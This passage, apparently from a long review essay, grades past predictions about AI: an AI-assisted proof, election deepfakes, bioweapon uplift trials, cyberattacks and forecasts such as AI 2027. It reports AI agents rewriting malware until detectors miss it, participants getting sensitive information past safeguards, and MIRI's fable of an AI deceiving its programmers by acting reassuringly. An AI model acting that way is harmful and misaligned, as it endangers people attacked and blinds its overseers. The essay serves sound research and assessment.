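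De Toffoli and Duede's demand predates Claude. Philosophers raised much the same objection after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem by having a computer check more cases than a person could. By 2021, De Toffoli had made shareability part of an account of mathematical knowledge. Most mathematicians still came to accept the four color theorem, and Alpöge and Claude's proof meets the standard they were using before November. De Toffoli and Duede openly want a stricter standard, and they accept that formal proofs are logically valid, so they aren't moving the goalposts. But calling the result an "empty triumph" gives it very little credit.

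The introduction to their article goes further and claims that no AI proof has yet given people insight. The October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample, since experts had already worked through it. So AI proofs don't have to be unreadable. Alpöge expects the longer proof to become much simpler too, though that is only a forecast.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of mathematicians, objected on the day of the announcement, before the checks were complete. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that AI companies value technical validity over accountability, clarity and understanding. It argues that no human being can reasonably claim responsibility for such a proof. It warns that scientific power is becoming concentrated in a few companies, and calls for democratic oversight of them.

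Mathematicians and other researchers had published similar principles in June, before the proof, in the Leiden Declaration, which asks people to "affirm the humanity of authorship" and to follow the principles of open science. The association's concern about accountability reflects this earlier standard for how people should do mathematics, which no theorem could show to be wrong. We therefore can't count the statement as a failed claim about what AI can do, or as an excuse for one.

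The statement includes one testable claim, that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the proof was correct. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it. "Confidence" is slightly weaker than "certainty", and Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of false statements. But two of the programs that accepted this proof have themselves been mathematically proved unable to accept a false one. Few long proofs by people would meet a standard of certainty that this proof fails.

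The mathematician Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. Persiflage argued that until recently a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that Conrad was still thinking that way. Now that a proof can exist without its author understanding it, people can study it after its release. Persiflage ended the post with "Now the work on RH can begin," and still tells students that understanding is the goal.

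A reader of the blog added that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians accept. The comparison is imperfect, because people wrote the papers that make up that proof, and each author could explain their own part. The Riemann proof may contain parts that no person has understood.

The Clay Institute set the conditions for its $1 million prize years before the proof. Huxiu reports that they include formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and international acceptance. The proof hasn't met them yet. Anyone who withholds final judgment for that reason is applying an old rule, although it dates from a time when expert scrutiny was the main way to find errors.

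### The parrots

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to the critics in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He took the phrase "stochastic parrots" from the 2021 paper by Bender and her co-authors. Some readers thought he was belittling language models, so he added a note explaining that the title was sarcastic.

The joke is a valid reply to people who use the phrase to mean that models only recombine text they have seen, because no earlier text contained a proof. It doesn't refute Bender's own point about meaning, since a proof is a string of symbols that follows formal rules.

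Aaronson made one prediction that could have proved wrong. On the day of the announcement, before the Lean and Mathlib communities had given their verdict, he wrote that he wasn't completely sure the proof would stand up but would bet on it, because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. He also expected mathematicians to be satisfied only once they could explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which would probably take years. De Toffoli and Duede want something close to that, but Aaronson doesn't think mathematicians must reach that point before we can say the theorem has been proved.

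### Had anyone named this theorem as a warning sign?

People who fear AI can also choose their criteria after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, wrote that over three decades the Riemann hypothesis was "the singular math result that had been named, in advance" as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky cites no earlier text that named it in the statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces.

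Older writing about AI risk does mention the Riemann hypothesis, but not as a warning sign. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested that a machine told to prove it might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. He was illustrating the danger of giving a powerful machine a narrow goal, and any hard problem would have served. In 2017 Yudkowsky himself argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people shouldn't expect a clear, agreed signal that AGI was near. A few people could still have named this theorem as their own signal, but then Yudkowsky should be able to say who they were.

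Part of his argument doesn't need that history. He says that when AI solved earlier famous problems, a skeptic could reasonably ask whether it was solving only the ones that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection because mathematicians had singled it out long before. David Hilbert reportedly said that if he woke after a thousand years, his first question would be whether anyone had proved it, and the Clay Institute named it one of its Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. These are good reasons to think that the theorem was hard and that nobody chose it afterward to make AI look good, but they don't show that proving it makes AI dangerous.

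Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Marcus also thinks the ability to test results was crucial, but he draws the opposite conclusion because formal verification is hard outside mathematics. They disagree about how exact a test has to be. Engineers can measure whether a new training method works, but they can't prove it in Lean. It would support Yudkowsky's view if AI soon became as good at inventing training methods as it now is at proving theorems, and Marcus's if it didn't, but neither of them said how long to wait before judging.

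## What became of warnings that language models would soon cause serious harm?

A warning of harm is harder to judge than a claim that AI will fail at a task, because if the harm hasn't happened by the predicted date, its absence alone doesn't show why. The warning may have been false or just early. It may have depended on a condition that never arose, or people may have listened and prevented the harm.

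Leaving aside fears that AI will escape human control, four warnings are old enough to check: those about fake text, election fakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Dario Amodei and Miles Brundage, who helped announce GPT-2 in 2019, also issued later warnings.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The paper gives no date or probability for any of them. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, wrote "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, so it hoped mainly to gain time.

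The next day, Howard (2019) summarized the complaints of many academics in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

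OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, and the full model in November. With the full model, it reported that people gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which the company considered too little to rely on alone. It also said that researchers still needed standards for studying bias. But it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some talk of spam and phishing.

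OpenAI released the full model because it added little to the next-largest version, which was already public and had a credibility score of 6.72, and because other developers had released larger models in the meantime. The decision did not rest on a finding that the text was harmless, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

Skeptics have since listed the episode among past false alarms about misinformation. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. He said OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a model in stages, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

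GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous. Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, and the feared wave of fakes did not follow. If OpenAI's delay in releasing it had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have appeared after the release. OpenAI had warned only that people could misuse GPT-2, so the lack of misuse doesn't refute the warning. Its broader prediction was that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably, and that has held up better.

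### The elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and wrote that AI was amplifying "distorted information that could destabilize societies". Many news stories predicted trouble at that year's elections. That January, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and that the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

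The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would make little difference. They argued that making false stories was already cheap and the hard part was getting people to see them, which AI does not make easier. They later examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections, and reported the results in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. In 39 cases nobody intended to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to read out what he typed. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that a similar fake made without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. An earlier version of the essay said that most of the uses were not deceptive, and they published a correction.

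Other counts gave similar results. The News Literacy Project catalogued more than 1,000 falsehoods about the US presidential election, and Gizmodo reports that only 6% were made with AI. In Bangladesh, crude fakes made without AI were more than 20 times as common as AI fakes. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute found just 27 viral AI-generated items during the European elections, and that they mostly reached people who already agreed with them.

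These studies can count only the fakes that somebody noticed. The most convincing ones, and those that people share in private messages, are the most likely to be missing. AI-written posts are also hard to recognize, as OpenAI had found with GPT-2. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the database may have gaps, though a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which began earlier, had only 133 entries. A count of fakes also doesn't measure their effects. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they had stirred up hostility between parties "seemingly quite effectively".

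On this evidence, the prediction that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections was false, and the gaps in the evidence would have to be enormous to change that. The World Economic Forum's own sentence is harder to fault, because "could" rules out so little. At least one person who had worried about AI fakes openly revised his view. The Oxford researcher Michael Osborne criticized "AI minimizers" in late 2023, but later compared AI's contribution to misinformation to a snowball's contribution to the ocean and, the Daily Beast reports, admitted that he had changed his mind.

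None of these counts covers 2025 or 2026, when the tools were better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company stopped influence operations between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists state propaganda institutions among the users. This is evidence that propagandists find AI useful, but not that they changed anyone's vote. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about what limits propaganda, better fakes alone should make little difference in later elections either.

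### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that AI could already supply some of the expert knowledge needed for a biological attack, though "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers put safeguards in place.

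His dates run from July 2025 to July 2026. He predicted what models would be able to do, so the absence of an attack would not refute him. The best evidence comes from trials that compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Researchers call the difference "uplift".

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked small teams to plan an attack on paper, some with access to a language model and some without. Experts then scored the plans. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* notes that the two groups' scores were statistically indistinguishable and that the experts judged no plan viable. Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against treating this study, or another published around the same time, as conclusive.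 With so few teams, the RAND study could easily have missed a real effect.

Later trials were larger or took place in laboratories. The table draws on the reports of the three newest trials, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier trials.

| Run by | Published | Participants | Type of task | Overall result |
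|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2024 | 15 teams | Written plans | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 100 people | Written answers | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| Anthropic | 2024 | 30 experts | Several kinds of weapon | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | 2026 | 57 novices | Work on a computer | Novices with AI 4.16 times as accurate |
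| Active Site | 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Reflection | 2026 | 20 people | Written plans | No material uplift from either of two models |

The two largest trials of 2026 seem to conflict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for difficult problems. Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four question sets with expert scores. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Four of the 77 with AI completed the main series of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

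The laboratory trial had too few successes to measure AI's effect precisely. The researchers' 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but it was still plausible that AI had no effect.

Some people attributed the result to "tacit knowledge", practical skill that can't be learned from text. If they were right, better models wouldn't help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation by reviewing the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models of mid-2025 had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only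 obstacle, and a trial with newer models might show more uplift.

The Reflection trial did use newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes ten people working with Reflection's model, Beam, and ten with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The company concluded that neither model materially helped novices. But nobody worked without AI, so the comparison shows only whether one model helped more than the other, and the report warns that the sample was small. In November, the company's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

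Brent and McKelvey (2025), also writing for RAND, reached a much more worrying conclusion than their colleagues had in 2024. They argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that even models from 2024 could guide a motivated user. They relied on their own conversations with the models, which can show what a model is able to explain but not how far a novice would get with the explanation. The two studies had different authors and addressed different questions, so the second was not a reversal by RAND.

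Companies changed their assessments before the trials gave a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It had concluded that the previous model did not. The company later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who had basic scientific training. This is a weaker claim than saying the model is dangerous, although news reports can easily conflate the two.

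In June 2026, near the end of the period he had named, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" those of cyberattack, so he still placed them in the future. His 2023 warning had not been borne out in the laboratory after two years, and the trials so far can't settle whether it had been after three.

Amodei also changed his account of what governments should have done. In 2023 he told senators that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. In 2026 he wrote that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real risks. He said Anthropic had ultimately decided to ask only for transparency at the time, and that mandatory testing was now due. His later position is sensible, but by that standard his 2023 request was premature.

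### Cyberattacks

Amodei mentioned cyberattacks only briefly in his testimony, saying he suspected similar misuse was possible there. That suspicion has held up better than what he said about biology.

In 2025 such warnings still looked premature. Early that year Brundage, who had left OpenAI, asked when AI would be capable of causing "a very serious incident", meaning billions in damage or hundreds of deaths. He answered, "Unfortunately, the answer seems to be this year". *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades forecasts after their dates have passed, rated this prediction "Likely false" because there was no strong sign that it had come true.

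Brundage wrote about capabilities that *could* cause a disaster, and these can exist for months before anyone uses them. People often remember the forecast as saying that a disaster would happen in 2025, and no such disaster did. Brundage did not say what kind of incident he had in mind or what would show that the capability existed, so even a careful grader has little basis for judging whether he was right.

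The evidence grew stronger in 2026. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that his company's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. If he is right, Brundage's warning was some months early. Amodei knows the model well, but his company sells it, and he was citing it to argue for new laws.

Anthropic's September report describes actual attacks. A group that the company links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. In another attack, criminals stole data belonging to about 200 companies by breaking into a single supplier, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself, while people chose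 the targets and reviewed what it had stolen.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a single campaign, probably backed by a state, in which AI carried out attacks largely on its own. By September 2026 the company had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Its report shows that the method has spread, but not how common such attacks have become overall, because Anthropic chose these cases for being notable and sees only what people do with its own models.

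The warnings that AI would make cyberattacks easier were right, though some came early. Warnings of a catastrophe need different evidence, because many familiar attacks can do great damage in total without any one of them killing hundreds of people.

### When does a precaution deserve the credit?

Anyone whose warning has not come true can say that precautions prevented the harm. Sometimes they did, but people can say this whether or not the precautions worked, so the claim needs further evidence.

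Suppose a pessimist gives some harm an 80% chance of happening if nobody takes precautions, and an optimist gives it 5%. Developers take precautions and the harm doesn't happen. If the precautions prevent 90% of such harms, the pessimist should have given this outcome a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92, and the optimist 1 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.995, so it is almost no evidence for either of them. If the precautions prevent only 10%, the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.955, and the outcome favors the optimist by more than three to one. A pessimist who wants to credit the precautions therefore has to show separately that they are effective, and even then the absence of harm doesn't confirm the warning.

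The most direct test of whether safeguards prevent harm would compare people using a model with its safeguards, people using the same model without them, and people with only the internet. If the safeguards work, the second group should do better than the other two. Anthropic's 2024 trial came close to this design, with three groups and two versions of Claude 3, one trained to be helpful and harmless and the other only to be helpful. It found no significant uplift, so it couldn't show that the safeguards had prevented anything. In a newer trial, Hong and colleagues used models whose safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so the classifiers can't explain why AI made so little difference in the laboratory. In another, by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Both results suggest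 that in mid-2025 the models' mistakes and the novices' lack of skill limited the danger more than safeguards did.

Where no such trial exists, we can look at places or times without the precaution. The release of the full GPT-2 was one such test, and models that anyone can download offer another, because users can remove their safeguards. If such a model is as capable as a protected one and has been available for long enough without leading to serious harm, the protected model's safeguards are probably not what prevented such harm.

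Anthropic reports that it found cyberattackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none using Fable or Mythos, which have stronger protections against such use. This is consistent with the protections working, but attackers may also have avoided those models because they were newer or harder to get, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The comparison also leaves out attackers who used other tools instead, so the safeguards could protect Anthropic's models without preventing many attacks.

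Records of blocked attempts are also useful if they contain enough detail. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic's September document describes five cases of researchers whose work could have helped someone develop a weapon, and that the company banned their accounts. To count these as harms averted, we would need evidence that the researchers intended harm, that Claude would have helped them more than other sources, and that they didn't switch to another model. Intent may be the hardest to establish, because much biological research has both peaceful and military uses.

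People who issue warnings can say in advance what would change their minds. In August 2019, OpenAI said it might withhold the full model if people misused the version it had just released or if a partner reported new findings. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in 2025, it said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 fell short of the danger threshold. Neither company said exactly how much evidence would change its decision.

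## How have researchers who fear losing control of AI treated their own failed predictions?

Some researchers fear that AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them and that people won't be able to stop them. They worry about this more than about people using AI for fake news, weapons or hacking. It is too early to say whether they are right, but we can already check some of their claims about how fast AI would improve and which problems would be hard to solve.

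### What AI 2027 predicted

The best-known forecast with specific dates is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about how a fictional company, OpenBrain, might build AI that speeds up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and co-author Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. Scott Alexander, who had retested Marcus's prompts, rewrote the text to make it livelier. In the story, AI agents are clumsy in 2025, and during 2027 AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. By the end of that year, there is a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

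*AI 2027* states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the team wrote what they thought most likely on the important points but filled in many details they knew were unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals. Any detailed scenario needs some filler, but unless the writers mark it in advance, they can decide afterward which of their misses were only filler.

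The title also misled people about the date. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A median is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening, and it comes later than the most likely year if the forecaster thinks a long delay is possible. When the story appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so "somewhat longer" understated Lifland's. If 2027 passes without such AI, that alone won't disconfirm either man's forecast.

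### How they graded themselves

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small research group, checked what the story *AI 2027* had predicted for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives each measurable prediction a "pace of progress", which is 1 if events moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

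The worst miss they described was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems. In the story, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the story, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

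Coding "time horizons" were harder to grade. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, rates a task by how long it takes a human expert, then finds the longest tasks a model completes at a given success rate. Progress matched the pace of a typical run of the AI 2027 forecasting model in which events went as fast as in the story, but it was only 66% as fast as the curve the AI 2027 team had originally shared. The original graph contained an error, and the team reported both figures.

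The overall score also depends on the averaging method. The team explained that it averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. This gave a score between 58% and 66%, lower than the 75% mean or 84% median of all 15 predictions weighted equally.

They graded the story's descriptions more generously, rating most of them as on pace, though some had already been true at publication and they admitted that one of these was "an easy one". They also acknowledged that the story had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real leader was at most about two months ahead. The story also said that chatbots would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", which they listed as a possible counterexample.

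### How their dates moved

The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave AI a 50% chance of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasts made up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The forecasts at publication |
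| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to their model, and a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the story, and a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Almost no change |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New ways to estimate when AI will automate coding |
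| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The team's changes to its forecast in 2025 led to headlines such as the Guardian's "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The team complained that reporters had exaggerated the delay by comparing the year it had called most likely in 2025 with a later median. The complaint was correct, but the team conceded that it hadn't displayed the old medians prominently. When a critic found mistakes in the model behind the forecast, the team paid him $500 and promised to fix most of them, but maintained that the main conclusion still held.

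*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gave several reasons for moving the dates closer. Time horizons had kept growing at their recent fast pace with new models, and coding agents were selling well. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That last change deserves more suspicion than the others, because it brings the date closer even if time horizons grow no faster.

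In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading post that raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. But they had dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, which may account for part of the rise.

In the August post, the team admitted new misses. China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026 as they had predicted, and the leading companies' security was worse than OpenBrain's in the story. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them "much more salient" than a year earlier. They may be right, but they chose the survey themselves. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds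 a similar pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, whose technical forecasts held up while most of the political and cultural ones did not.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also changed what the dates mean. The team had never made clear whether their forecasts assumed that nobody would slow AI down. Their forecasts from August onward do assume this. The change makes the forecasts clearer but harder to refute, because a government or company might slow AI down a little, and nobody could be sure how much difference that made.

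Then, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the world five months ahead of the story. Three months earlier, their model had given that less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. They said the model had been wrong and looked for the cause, but could not find a clear one. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

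This is a full revision, but it relies heavily on one report about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times, and at the low end AI's share would be only about 1.2 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, adds that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts at everything else, since progress in other fields may require data that takes time to collect. He had largely endorsed METR's findings but later grew uneasy about what people were inferring from them.

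Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He complains that many people who changed their forecasts in November were "fixing their failure to update previously". The table gives his complaint some support, since Kokotajlo moved his forecast later several times in a row, then earlier several times in a row. A forecaster who takes in all the evidence as it arrives should rarely produce such runs, though a few can happen by chance.

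### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, found that her forecast of AI progress on software tasks was too low. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a human 24 hours, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. She reported in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours in February. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. But because ten months of the year remained, Cotra called her forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the figure would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

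She had also made ten forecasts about particular tasks. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and one she thought it had about a 20% chance of doing. In August, Planned Obsolescence published her provisional scores.

| Area | Task given about 80% | Status in August | Task given about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
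| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding with 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | Close | Make a short film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as one of the best | Not done |
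| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The probabilities she assigned imply that AI should reach about five of the ten by December. By mid-August it had clearly reached two and probably a third, and a fourth was arguable, so the count alone is consistent with her original probabilities.

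Cotra passed up some chances to score herself kindly. She first announced that the forecast about journals "had now clearly fallen", but changed the score to ambiguous after readers pointed out that AI might not explain its mathematics well enough to write the paper. She thought AI should find the party easy, but she hadn't seen it happen. She used two AI models to help her score. Fable's assessment was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, but Cotra agreed with the other model's assessment that it probably had not.

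Researchers at Redwood Research, another AI safety group, have also reported errors in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) described having seen good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but reported that progress, though faster than usual, had come without the large jumps those arguments suggested. A year later, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported an underestimate, calling it "a key place where I was wrong". The expectation had been that time horizons would be about four times as long on software tasks whose results are easy to check, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long.

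### Did GPT-4 refute an old argument about human values?

Predictions that are part of a theory are harder to check than predicted dates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has argued since long before language models that a superintelligence would be very hard to align with human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 showed that part of this problem was easier than MIRI had said.

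He starts from the premise that MIRI's writers saw two separate difficulties, first specifying a function that ranks outcomes much as people would, and then making an AI pursue it. Nate Soares of MIRI drew this distinction in a 2017 talk, saying that the critical work was mostly in designing a process for learning values, and in ensuring that the part of the AI that chooses actions was "correctly hooked up" to the result.

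Barnett's next premise is that MIRI expected specifying human values to be hard in itself. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In the 2017 talk he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. "As fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," he said. A page on Arbital, a site that carried much of MIRI's writing, called the complexity of human values "a central foreseen difficulty".

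Barnett also argues that the standard was ordinary human judgment, so it would be unfair to demand superhuman moral wisdom now. In an essay on wishes, Yudkowsky imagined asking a genie to get your mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out. He wrote that a safe wish would have to contain "all the judgments you would make", which Barnett takes to mean the judgments already in your brain.

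The last premise is that GPT-4 comes close to this standard. It usually does what people mean, and it gives reasonable answers when someone asks whether an outcome is good. Barnett stresses that programmers can see and use these answers, whereas an AI that privately understood our values might lie about them or keep silent. He concludes that MIRI should now think alignment is somewhat easier than it did before. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI ever said an advanced AI would fail to understand them.

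Barnett says Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger reply that they were always worried about what a system cares about, not what it knows. The earlier texts contain good evidence for this. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI said that it wasn't enough to build systems "smart enough to figure out the intended goals", because they "must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them". In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky told a fable about an AI whose programmers tell it to produce smiles. As it gets smarter, it works out that they would object to its plans for their brains, and it uses this knowledge to deceive them by behaving reassuringly.

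Another objection is that programmers could always have asked a person whether an outcome was good, so a machine that answers about as well adds little. Barnett thinks having such a judge inside a computer adds a lot. A machine can answer far more questions than a person could, but he defines the original problem partly as finding a function "that can be optimized safely", which is a stricter test than agreeing with people about ordinary cases. A powerful AI that searched for the outcome GPT-4 rated highest might find a horrible one. MIRI's early writing discussed such extreme cases at length, and GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary questions are little evidence of how it would rate them.

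The texts treated specifying human values as a serious obstacle, and the ease with which language models learned to judge everyday cases should count as some evidence against that. MIRI is right that the texts did not say a smart AI would misunderstand us. Their clearest mistake was about the order of events. In 2010 a commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." AI has now understood English sentences for years without gaining that control. Bensinger has admitted that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early, and called this "an update to some of our models of AI".

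That admission is a revision. The rest of MIRI's reply is a reframing. It is largely honest, since the distinction between knowing human values and caring about them was in print years before GPT-4, but it doesn't address the separate warnings about specification that Barnett quoted. None of the passages he quoted gives a probability or names a test, so both sides can find support in them.

### Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky

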